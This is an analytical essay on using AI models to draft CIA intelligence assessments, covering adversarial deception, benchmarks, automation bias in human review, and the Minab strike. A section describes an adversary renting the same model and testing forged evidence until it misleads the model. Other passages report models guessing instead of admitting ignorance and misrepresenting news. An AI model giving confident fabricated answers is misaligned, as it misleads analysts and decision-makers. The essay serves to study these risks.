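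Bruce Frost, whose company sells AI to the government, told the same audience that it is usually better to build a model for intelligence from scratch than to convert a commercial one. But the CIA probably has far less text than the companies that train the leading models. It could instead train a commercial model further on its own reporting, as NGA has begun to do. However, a model trained on a tightly held report might reveal its contents to someone without the right clearance. The agency might therefore need several models, each trained on only some of its reporting.

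These are mostly problems with current tools and with how agencies store what they know. A few gaps would remain for any machine. For example, if Arland's president has faced a decision about war only twice, machines and human analysts alike have only those two cases to learn from.

### Deception aimed at a particular model

Intelligence agencies study people who are trying to fool them. If Arland wants the CIA to mistake an attack for an exercise, it can forge memos, stage phone calls and move empty trucks. It can't test the plan on the CIA's Arland analyst beforehand. But if it guesses which commercial model the CIA uses, it can rent the same one and, without breaking into any CIA system, try hundreds of versions until it finds the mix of evidence that most often produces the word "exercise."

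Armed forces are already racing to use analytic software in their operations and to defeat the other side's, according to NDU Press (2026), the publisher of the US National Defense University. Its examples include drone warfare between Russia and Ukraine. A country that tries to defeat software guiding drones would have a strong motive to try the same with software that drafts judgments for a US president.

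People fall for forgeries too, and a model might catch some that they miss, because it can compare a memo with thousands of genuine ones. The CIA can also withhold the names of the models it uses, as it did with the commercial models behind Osiris, so that an adversary doesn't know which ones to target. It could show the same evidence to models from different developers and treat disagreement as a warning. However, only a few companies make the most capable models, and models trained on similar text may share weaknesses.

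A better model would be harder to fool, but if Arland could rent it, Arland could still practice fooling it. A model that only the CIA had would largely avoid this problem.

### Why human sources may become more valuable

Mulligan (2026), a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer, argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that AI will make human sources more important, and gives three reasons.

The first argument is economic. AI will make it cheap to collect and process satellite images and other technical intelligence, so most countries will have plenty of it. Mulligan compares this to betting on horses, where gamblers who used statistics made fortunes in the 1980s. Once every serious bettor used them, the odds reflected the statistics, and the advantage went back to people with insight that others lacked. Similarly, a source in Arland's cabinet is worth more if every government can buy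 pictures of Arland's port.

The second reason is that a government can hide its real communications among fakes. Suppose Arland's officials make 10 important phone calls a day and its security service adds 100 convincing fakes. An analyst who picks a call at random has a 1 in 11 chance of hearing a real one. A source who knows that the defense minister phoned the port director on Tuesday can identify a real call, even without knowing what they said.

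Mulligan's third reason is that AI may make electronic messages less trustworthy by imitating voices and perhaps weakening encryption. Officers would then rely more on brief meetings and dead drops, which are hiding places where one person leaves something for another to collect.

But AI also helps sources lie. Someone who invented secrets for money used to need a good memory and a talent for storytelling. A model on a home computer can now keep the story consistent and produce documents to support it. Mulligan mentions a system that used facial movements and other cues to tell liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory, and expects it to do worse in the field. Even if it were 98 percent accurate for both groups, in a pool of 1,000 sources with 20 liars it would flag about 20 liars and about 20 honest sources.

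Mulligan's argument is about collecting intelligence, and it could be right even if AI wrote every assessment. Mulligan would consider having an AI officer handle the first contact with strangers who walk in offering secrets. The argument still affects who should write judgments, because evidence about a leader's intentions may come from a few people case officers know personally. The software would have only the officers' written records of how reliable those people are.

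### A shared system as a target

If every analyst uses the same AI co-worker, anyone who breaks into it could learn what the whole agency is asking and might be able to change the answers. News of a breach in November 2026 showed why the questions alone are worth protecting.

Cooper (2026) reported on November 24, in *An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says*, that the breach affected an unclassified system that handles open-source intelligence. Analysts at the CIA and ODNI use the system to study material such as websites, commercial satellite images and data bought from brokers. The breach exposed unclassified information belonging to the CIA and at least two other spy agencies, according to The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times story that first disclosed the breach.

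A source in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) said that the exposure was limited, that it did not involve classified networks or information, and that no other systems were at risk. A source in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) said the disruption was over by the time the story broke. Both sources were unnamed, and the CIA declined to comment.

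Backus and Miller (2026) wrote the same day, in *CIA hacked in cybersecurity breech*, that it was not clear what the intruders had taken, who they were or how they got in. According to an AI-generated summary above the Straits Times reprint, investigators suspect China but have not confirmed it.

Neither Starks nor Cooper identifies the system as Osiris or mentions AI tools on it, so the breach is not evidence that AI made the CIA easier to hack. It still matters here because, as Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks, analysts' searches can show an adversary what US intelligence cares about and what it is missing, even when the documents are public. Conversations with an AI co-worker could reveal more than searches, because analysts would explain their questions to it. For example, a request to list the signs of an attack before June 15 gives away more than a search for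 "Arland berth 5".

Systems without AI can also leak, and so can people. Harold Nicholson, who taught at the CIA, sold the names of its trainees to Moscow. A central system can at least record who looked at what, and the agency can divide it so that one intruder doesn't reach everything. But the more the CIA divides the system, the less it gains from Ratcliffe's plan to connect its data.

Sharing a model could also weaken the check that agencies now provide on each other by judging the evidence separately. If the CIA and the NSA had asked the same model about Putin's aims in 2016, they might have reported the same level of confidence without any better reason to agree. If they used different models, they would have to work out whether a disagreement came from the evidence or the software. A better model would make both problems worse, because more analysts would rely on it.

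### Objections that a better model could answer

Linda Weissgold ran CIA analysis from March 2020 to April 2023, according to INSA's *Linda Weissgold*. On the CIA podcast, apparently recorded the month before she left, her main objection was that analysts must be able to explain why they think what they think, and a chatbot could not do this "right now at least." She did not want to base analysis on one until the agency understood its algorithms and the information it drew on.

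Breaking Defense's *3 ways intel analysts are using artificial intelligence right now* (2023) reported that her view had become more nuanced by that December. She had always dreaded that someone would find an overlooked paper in a safe after an assessment came out, and AI could now check for missed material. She hoped it would eventually tell analysts when something had happened for the first time. But she still believed it would never replace them, and called it "not a substitute for an analyst," according to MeriTalk. Her main reason was that even programmers couldn't fully explain a model's answers. That is a better reason to think AI can't replace analysts yet than to think it never will, because researchers may learn to explain those answers.

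The argument of Sean Barnes, a retired CIA officer who taught analytic tradecraft, has the same difficulty. In *Language Machines*, Barnes (2026) would let analysts use language models to suggest hypotheses and challenge assumptions, but never for final estimates. Barnes says better engineering won't make the models transparent, yet concludes that they are unfit for analysis only "until" they can show their work, so that objection would disappear if they could.

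Barnes also points out that analysts learn to ask who wrote a document and why. A model has no career to protect or government to please, so its biases are harder to trace. But analysts also rely on satellites and radar, which have no motives either, and judge these tools by how accurate they have been. The CIA could judge a model the same way wherever it can later find out what happened.

McAuliffe told the April conference that no AI in government or industry could yet explain its decisions and reasoning. Wayne McCool was more optimistic and thought AI could help analysts set confidence levels if experts integrated it properly.

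Objections to the quality of AI's writing have become outdated fastest. Around 2018, ODNI sponsored a public contest for software that could imitate analysts' reports. The best entry looked good but didn't make much sense, according to Breaking Defense. About eight years later, Ellis said the CIA had used AI to generate a real report.

McCool raised a different objection, which would apply to any machine. He said AI cannot make judgments based on values and should have no part in choosing targets or justifying force. This applies less to assessments than to targeting, because analysts aren't supposed to recommend policy either. But values do influence when to warn. Suppose leaders think that failing to evacuate US citizens before an attack would be ten times as bad as evacuating them needlessly. They should order an evacuation once the chance of an attack passes 1 in 11, or about 9 percent.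 If they think it would be only twice as bad, they should wait until the chance passes 1 in 3. A model can do this calculation, but elected leaders have to decide how much worse one mistake is than the other.

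## How well AI does the work of an analyst

Several of the skeptics' objections depend on how good the models are, which public tests can partly measure. Teams of AI programs now forecast about as well as teams of professional forecasters, and software is good at sorting documents. There is less evidence on whether AI can work out what incomplete information means. The public test that most closely follows an analyst's workflow used models that are now old, and the CIA does not appear to have published any results of its own.

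### Finding and summarizing documents

*CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) tests language models on the work of cyber threat analysts, who study hackers and, like other intelligence analysts, turn documents into reports. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of such tests, describes the test's three stages. The models first judged whether each of 488 articles was relevant. They then followed leads through 55 web addresses, and finally drafted a report naming a likely attacker, with a level of confidence and recommendations. The models did adequately at the first stage and worse at each later one.

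The review compares the first-stage result with another study's F1 score of 0.94. F1 combines the share of relevant items that the software finds with the share of flagged items that are relevant. Suppose both are 94 percent, and 200 of the day's 4,000 items about Arland are relevant. The software would flag 200 items, 188 of them relevant, and miss the other 12 relevant items. An analyst who read the first 200 items to arrive would find about 10 of the relevant ones. But the software's misses may not be random. If all 12 come from the one source who writes in a regional dialect, the analyst could lose that source entirely.

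These results probably understate what current software can do. Some of the models were from GPT-4's generation, and the researchers tested all of them alone, not as agents that can plan and correct a search.

Newer tests use much larger sets of documents. In September 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a set of hard science questions from its main index because models had nearly mastered them. It added two tests, AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. AA-Briefcase simulates projects that would take weeks, each with many linked tasks and thousands of source files. Graders assess whether the model completed the tasks and the quality of its analysis and presentation. GDP.pdf tests reasoning about documents totaling 4,592 pages. Both tests resemble an analyst's search through an agency's files more than an exam does, though a model's overall score on the index also reflects other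 skills.

Cost also limits how much an agency can have a model read. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that a new model, GPT-6.2 Sol, matched OpenAI's previous top model on the index at about 15 percent of the cost per task. An agency that can afford to have a good model read only the 500 most promising items about Arland might soon be able to have it read all 4,000.

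### Citing sources and admitting ignorance

In 2025 tests by the European Broadcasting Union, AI assistants misrepresented the news in 45 percent of cases, according to the data-graphics site Voronoi. A long answer with one serious distortion could count as a failure, but this is still a poor result for a task close to what Osiris does with foreign news.

A simple program can catch citations to articles that don't exist. Citations to a real article that doesn't support the sentence are more dangerous in intelligence because the endnote looks fine, as it would for the claim that Arland's army had requisitioned the berths.

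Models also differ greatly in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual recall that penalizes wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which an AI agent wrote from authoritative academic and industry sources (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience* page).

One of its results is a "hallucination rate," which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly. The other questions in that group are mostly ones where the model admitted that it didn't know. The company's results from October and November 2026 show a wide spread:

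| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

A rate of 59 percent is a share of the questions a model did not get right, not of all the questions. If a model got 600 of 1,000 questions right, at that rate it would answer 236 of the other 400 wrongly, or about 24 percent of the total. A model that got only 400 right but had a rate of 4 percent would give 24 wrong answers, or about 2 percent of the total.

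A model that answers more questions correctly does not necessarily guess less. In November, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, but when it didn't have the right answer, it usually guessed instead of declining to answer. For an intelligence agency, avoiding guesses may matter more than knowing facts. The CIA can supply facts through retrieval, but the model still has to recognize when the retrieved documents don't contain the answer. The rates would probably be different with documents in front of the model, so the CIA would have to measure them again on its own material. Rebecca Hersman's remark that models tend not to admit when they lack an answer fits some of these models much better than others.

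### Planted falsehoods

Software can cite its sources accurately and still repeat a lie. Suppose Arland's security service places a false story about a spring exercise on ten news sites. A model might find all ten articles, summarize them accurately and cite each one. Every citation would pass a check, but the analyst would see ten separate sources when the story came from only one.

Auditors have caught public chatbots repeating false claims from propaganda sites made to look like news. How often this happens depends on the claim, the model and the search tool, so the CIA could not use a failure rate from the open web to predict how its own system would do. A useful test would mix planted documents with genuine ones and record whether the model detected that the planted ones had a common origin. Software has an advantage here because it can compare the dates and wording of ten articles in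 seconds. But Arland could remove the most obvious clues by having a model rewrite the story ten times.

### Forecasting against professionals

A finished assessment often predicts what will happen, and forecasting is the part of an analyst's job with the best public data on how well AI does it. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which bots built on language models compete against ten professional forecasters. Metaculus chooses the professionals for their track records on its site and for explaining their reasoning clearly.

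Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the comparison, which ran from January to April 2026. It included 173 bots and 297 scored questions, 99 of which the professionals also answered. Metaculus chose the ten best bots using only the other questions, so a bot could not get onto the team through good luck on the shared ones. The professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots had to answer in the last 90 minutes of those three days, without seeing what the professionals thought. On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

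The score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

Suppose the bots give a 70 percent chance that Arland will hold its exercise, and the professionals give 80 percent. If Arland holds it, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.8), or about −13. If Arland doesn't, the bots score about +41, because they gave the right outcome a 30 percent chance and the professionals gave it 20 percent. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

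Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average for each season in which it faced the professionals:

| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A team would average about −20 if it gave the correct outcome a 57 percent chance whenever the professionals gave it 70 percent. A team averaging −0.26 would give it 69.8 percent, which is no practical difference. Nearly all of the improvement came between mid-2025 and early 2026, after four seasons with no clear progress.

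The summer result doesn't prove that the teams are equally good. If they were, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time, but such a gap would also be common if one team were slightly better. In the spring, the professionals outscored the bots on 64 percent of the questions, and the average was close only because many of the bots' wins were larger. The best people also remain ahead of the best single bots. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

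An analyst using a chat assistant might not get forecasts this good. Metaculus also entered its own simple bots, which searched for news and gave the results to a model with a standard prompt. The best of these came 18th in the spring. The winning bot, according to its developer, ran several research tools in parallel and combined the results of several runs. Combining more bots doesn't necessarily improve forecasts. In the summer, the ten best bots scored −0.26 as a team, but Wilson found that a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Alexander (2026) estimated in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models were about six months behind specialized forecasting systems.

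A second comparison supports the same conclusion but has bigger problems. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the best model had earlier trailed them on Brier score, where lower is better, with 0.101 to their 0.081.

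Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from July 2024 and came from individuals who worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the result. But the Forecasting Research Institute also warned that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human data ages, and planned to collect new forecasts in fall 2026.

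Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the forecasters could see the market's price. *The copier line* calculated that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than if they had copied that price, and that none demonstrably did better. This criticism matters more for intelligence work than the previous one because an analyst studying Arland's harbor has no market price to copy. The Metaculus results are less exposed to this problem because the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts.

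### How accurate human analysts are

The professionals in these contests are not intelligence analysts, and nobody outside the CIA knows how accurate its analysts are. According to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), most intelligence organizations do not routinely track the accuracy of their forecasts, so the CIA may not know either.

Canada is an exception. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, collected 1,514 forecasts from reports that a Canadian intelligence unit produced between March 2005 and December 2011. The unit's analysts attached numerical probabilities to their predictions, and subject specialists determined what had happened in each case. The analysts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases, and their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074. A forecaster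 who gave every event the same probability, equal to the share of predicted events that happened, would have scored 0.240.

The analysts were also too cautious. Events they gave a 75 percent chance happened more often than that. Mandel and Barnes tried a simple correction that moved most forecasts closer to 0 or 100 percent, turning 75 percent into 90 percent, for example. This reduced the typical gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies from about 13 percentage points to under 5. An agency could make this correction with a spreadsheet if it had recorded its past forecasts and their outcomes.

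Brier scores depend heavily on how hard the questions are, so the Canadian analysts' score of 0.074 does not show that they were better than the superforecasters, who scored 0.081. In one forecast, the Canadian analysts put the chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months at only 10 percent. Such a forecast is right in most six-month periods, even if the analyst has no special insight.

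The study also left out some of the least clear forecasts. About 20 percent of the forecasts with a number had an ambiguous outcome, and about 16 percent of all forecasts had no number and used words such as "could" or "might." Adding the first group raised the average Brier score to 0.090, and treating the second as 50 percent forecasts raised it to 0.097. Both scores are still good. Mandel and Barnes (2017) studied a larger sample in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, but could score only 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts, using the usual meaning of words such as "likely." The analysts in that sample were also well calibrated but too cautious.

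Evidence from the United States is harder to interpret. Two researchers compared intelligence reports with a prediction market that US agencies ran for their own staff, and the market looked more accurate. Because the reports rarely included numbers, readers had to estimate the probabilities the authors had in mind. *Too soon to tell*, a reply to that study, points out that these estimates closely tracked the readers' own opinions, so the comparison may have measured the accuracy of those opinions more than that of the reports. The readers' own forecasts, made after reading the reports, were slightly more accurate than the market's.

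No public study seems to have tested intelligence analysts and current AI systems on the same questions. The fairest comparison would also give both the same secret documents. If AI systems can already match professional forecasters using public information, access to secrets may be one of the analysts' main advantages, and the CIA could give AI systems that access too.

### Weighing alternatives

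In a forecasting tournament, someone else has already written down the possible outcomes, but an analyst who wants to know why Arland is clearing its harbor starts without a list of answers. Metaculus sensibly prompted its own bots to consider both sides of a question. The prompt told the model to describe one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes, and to remember that the world usually changes slowly. Each bot did this five times and combined the results.

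The drafting stage of *CyberThreat-Eval* is closer to this problem. To work out who carried out a cyberattack, an analyst has to compare several suspects, one of whom may have copied another's methods. Experts judged the models' reports partly on accuracy, completeness and whether they credited their sources. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* reports that no model reached a standard analysts would accept on the complex cases. Because the models were old and the test came from a single organization, the result is better evidence of which part of the job is hardest than of what AI can't do today.

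Policymakers often want to know what will happen if they do something, such as whether Arland will be less likely to attack if the United States sends a warship. In tests about a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there told Alexander that the models had probably improved since then but were still behind the best people.

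A correct answer can still suggest the wrong cause. For example, attacks might be more common after warships arrive because Washington sends ships when it is already worried, not because the ships provoke anyone. To test whether models can distinguish correlation from causation, the institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a strategy game. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the outcomes, which the CIA can't do with Arland.

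### Stating uncertainty

People are not very good at expressing probabilities in words, and the consequences can be serious. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, US military planners put its chance of success at about 30 percent. According to *Value of Precision* (2017), they told President Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success." The general who wrote the phrase thought readers would take it to mean "not too good," but Kennedy took it as encouragement.

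The Metaculus results suggest that the best systems' probability estimates are good. The scoring rule heavily penalizes false certainty. On the basic scale in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who goes from 99 to 99.9 percent gains 0.009 points if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it doesn't. A badly overconfident team would have struggled to come within 0.26 points of the professionals. Part of the team's success came from taking the median of its forecasts, which removes the most extreme ones. A single AI co-worker drafting a key judgment would not have that protection unless the CIA built it in.

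A model might also calculate a good probability but describe it wrongly, such as by writing "roughly even chance" in the draft when it had calculated a 70 percent chance. The CIA could check for this by collecting several hundred judgments in which the software wrote "likely" and counting how many came true. The share should fall between 55 and 80 percent, the range that ICD 203 assigns to the word. Mandel and Barnes have shown that researchers can score verbal forecasts this way.

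ICD 203 also requires analysts to state their confidence in the basis for a judgment, which forecasting contests do not test. A contest would give a 60 percent chance of attack the same score whether it rested on one nervous port employee or six independent sources. A president might treat the two differently, for example by waiting a day for more information in the first case. How to test a model against ICD 203 as a whole is still an open question.

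### What public tests cannot show about secret work

Tournament organizers choose questions whose outcomes they can verify within months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver or what gasoline will cost in April. Intelligence questions are often less clear-cut, so a bot that is excellent at tournament questions could be mediocre at working out what a foreign leader wants. An analyst also has to assume that Arland might forge documents to mislead them, a problem a bot doesn't face when it forecasts gasoline prices.

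An average score over many questions is also a poor measure of how well a team predicts rare disasters. Suppose two of 99 questions are about whether a war will start. A team could miss both wars and still do well overall if it was good at the other 97, but an intelligence agency that missed both would have failed at one of its most important jobs.

The software could perform better or worse with secret material. A well-placed source might make a hard question easy, but the software may lack the background to interpret a fragmentary raw report. The results would also depend on which model the CIA uses, what it can search and how the agency has set it up.

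Agencies can test the software on old cases, as the DIA plans to do with its agents, but the model's training data may include the outcomes. A model trained in 2026 has processed accounts of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, so "predicting" the invasion from documents written in 2021 would prove very little. Testers could limit the test to events that happened after the model's training ended, but there might be few of them, and each new model would need new cases.

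The CIA could run a better test than outsiders can, because its files contain cases whose outcomes never became public. A commercial model could not have learned those outcomes in training. The agency could give the software the documents that analysts had at the time and compare its judgments with theirs. It could then publish the scores without revealing what the cases were about.

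## Whether human reviewers catch the errors, and who answers for them

Even the best models make mistakes, so the CIA's plan depends on people catching those mistakes before a report reaches its readers. Simple News Channel quotes Ellis promising to ensure that "human beings are the ones making key decisions." In experiments, people who work with AI often miss its errors, although experts doing their own jobs seem to miss fewer than paid volunteers. If a wrong report gets through, US policy holds people responsible for it but doesn't specify which people.

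### What a person would have to do

A person could take part in an AI-assisted report on Arland in at least four ways:

- Writing: the analyst reads the evidence, reaches a judgment and writes it down. Software only finds documents and checks the draft.
- Editing: software writes the draft, and the analyst opens the sources and rewrites whatever they don't support.
- Approving: the analyst reads a finished draft and either sends it on or rejects it.
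- Overseeing: AI agents send out reports all day. The analyst reads a sample and can stop the agents if something looks wrong.

Ellis's promise would plainly hold if the analyst writes the report. It could hold if the analyst edits it, provided they test its judgment as well as its prose. An analyst who only oversees the agents decides how to set them up and when to stop them, while the software decides what each report says. A photo caption in a longer version of Defense One's story says humans would "still be looped into the process," which fits all four.

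Whether an analyst's approval means the errors have been caught depends on how much time the analyst has. If a draft contains 40 sourced claims and the analyst needs three minutes to check each one against its source, the whole draft takes two hours. An analyst who receives four drafts in an eight-hour day has just enough time to check them all. One who receives 40 has 12 minutes for each, which is enough to read the draft but not the sources. Both analysts approve a draft by clicking the same button, so the approval doesn't show whether the sources were checked.

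ODNI's AI directive, ICD 505, requires that staff be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" AI's findings when appropriate. The analyst with 12 minutes would have almost no chance to do that. To keep Ellis's promise, the CIA would have to limit how many drafts each reviewer receives or choose which reports get the full two hours.

### How often people miss AI's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers documented it long before chatbots existed. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes, covered aviation, medicine and the military and attributed the bias to limited attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the bias persists with newer AI tools, and that its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether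 people are accountable for the result.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss problems the software did not flag. An analyst who approves the AI's statement that Arland's army has requisitioned the berths makes an error of commission. An analyst who fails to notice that the draft never mentions the missing ammunition makes an error of omission. Errors of omission are probably more common, because the draft contains no sentence to check.

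Adding a person to an AI system doesn't always improve the result. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to help when people alone were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI alone was better. Many of the systems tested are now old, but as models improve, a person's changes could make the answer worse on more of an analyst's tasks.

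Newer experiments show that what reviewers see affects how well they catch errors. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) gave people several kinds of AI help with fact-checking AI-written text. When the AI was wrong, showing its evidence, reasoning and verdict together cut the odds of a correct answer by slightly more than half. A checker who would have been right 70 percent of the time alone would drop to about 52 percent. Showing only the verdict, or leaving it out, produced smaller drops that could have been chance. A wrong answer with a good argument seems to mislead people more than one without an argument, which is a problem for software that writes polished assessments.

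*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports results for 122 low-confidence questions. On the 46 that the AI got right, seeing its top two answers raised people's accuracy from 43.5 to 60.9 percent. On the 76 it got wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers took this gap as a sign of over-reliance, but the evidence is fairly weak because the help did not clearly make anyone worse. Other participants answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers. They showed no such gap, but they got only 35.8 percent right on the questions that the AI had answered correctly, so they also lost the benefit of its answers.

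Fluent text does not always increase the bias. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people used an AI's predictions about strangers' incomes and whether offenders would commit another crime. Adding a language model's written analysis made no significant difference to their accuracy or to how often they accepted the AI's wrong answers.

Who the reviewers are may matter more. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who are paid little per task and so have good reason to hurry. All four studies without the bias tested experts on tasks that fit their work. Three others also tested experts on realistic tasks and found the bias, but with much weaker evidence. This is encouraging for the CIA, because its analysts know their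 subjects and have careers at stake. But the studies are few, and experts who are bored after reviewing many drafts in a day may also rush.

None of these experiments tested intelligence officers reviewing an AI-written assessment. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that earlier studies mostly used multiple-choice decisions with a right answer. *Who's Sense is This?* (2026) reports that researchers have also paid little attention to over-reliance in sensemaking, which means building an explanation from scattered information. Sensemaking is most of what an analyst does. The same paper suggests that good early results lead people to trust AI, and that its speed then tempts them to use its output unchanged. If so, a trial in the first month would overstate how careful the CIA's reviewers will be a year later.

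### What helps reviewers

According to research summarized in *Trusting the Tool*, people rely on AI less blindly if they have to decide before they see its recommendation. Explanations can make over-reliance worse, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. An AI co-worker could therefore link each claim to the exact passage in the port employee's report. An analyst can read that passage in seconds, but would need much longer to check three persuasive paragraphs on why Arland will attack.

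Asking reviewers to stop and think helps less predictably. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people reviewed plans and drafts, some containing errors, that an AI had produced for writing tasks. Those given prompts about assumptions missed errors least often, and those given "what if" prompts missed them most often. The difference between these two groups was small, and no other pair of groups differed significantly.

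Software could also check the AI's output. Speakers on information warfare at the April summit worried that people would trust an AI's confident but "potentially poisoned" output, the Special Competitive Studies Project reported. They recommended using small models, trained on vetted data, to detect manipulation before it reaches policymakers. But software reviewers can also accept claims too readily. *Trusting the Tool* examines whether language models that look for security flaws rely too much on another program's assurances.

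The CIA could find out how good its reviewers are by planting known errors in some drafts and counting how many they catch. Airport screeners face a similar test, in which software adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. The agency would have to remove every planted error before a report went out.

### How small errors add up

Suppose that each of the 40 sourced claims in an AI-written assessment has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, and that one error doesn't make another more likely. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.98 to the 40th power, or about 45 percent. The chance of at least one error is therefore about 55 percent. Reviewers who catch half the errors reduce the chance that a given claim is still wrong to 1 percent, and so on:

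| Share of errors reviewers catch | Chance that at least one remains |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 15% |
| 95% | 4% |

A second reviewer who caught 80 percent of what the first missed would cut the 15 percent to about 3 percent. But the second reviewer won't help if both overlook the same plausible mistakes.

Reviewers can also introduce errors. The draft has about 39 accurate claims and, on average, 0.8 wrong ones. A reviewer who catches half the errors removes 0.4 per report. If the same reviewer also wrongly "corrects" one accurate claim in 100, that adds back about 0.39.

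Errors that share a cause can be harder to catch than independent ones. Suppose the search returns an outdated file in 5 percent of reports, making 16 of the 40 claims in each one wrong, and all the other reports are perfect. The average error rate is still 2 percent, but only 5 percent of reports contain a mistake, instead of the 55 percent expected if errors were independent. A reviewer could easily miss all 16 wrong claims in a report, because they support one another and each one matches its source.

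The calculation also gives every error it counts the same weight, so a wrong date counts as much as a wrong claim that Arland has moved its field hospitals. It doesn't count omissions, even when the draft leaves out a crucial report.

### The strike on a school in Minab

Outdated information may have contributed to a missile strike on a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. At least one US missile hit the school on February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran. AP (2026) reported that more than 100 children died. US and Israeli forces struck over 1,000 targets within 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled platform that runs on Palantir software, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

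Press reports mostly agree that the data was old. The New York Times (2026) reported that by March 11, military investigators had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible and that outdated targeting data may have led to the mistake. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, says an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but nobody saw the note because the military's systems were not connected. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), CNN's sources said the targeting platform had displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, which officials ignored for "expediency."

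Accounts differ more on the role of AI. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). Bloomberg also reported that an unreleased Pentagon review blamed staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as well as the old intelligence, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a newsletter that openly opposes the Trump administration.

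Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's language model, at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reported that a chatbot like Claude apparently played no decisive role in choosing targets. In October David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said he believed a human had made the final decision.

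In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had used AI to identify the school as a target, Air Force Times reported. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings, so outsiders can't tell whether AI caused the mistake or only passed on an old one.

If Petraeus is right, a person's approval did not prevent the strike. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Many people worked in parallel, so each target may have had more than 86 seconds of attention, but probably less than it would have had at a slower pace.

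An intelligence assessment could contain the same kind of mistake. If Arland turned a barracks into a school three years ago, an AI co-worker could accurately cite a four-year-old report and still be wrong. A warning about the report's age would help only if the analyst had time to act on it. The missed note also supports Ratcliffe's plan to connect the CIA's data. Software that searched public sources might have prevented the strike, because the school had its own website.

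But Minab offers little evidence of how well analysts would check a written draft, because nothing published about the case shows that an officer misread a language model's prose. A finished assessment also usually goes through several reviewers over days, and a president can ask questions before acting on it.

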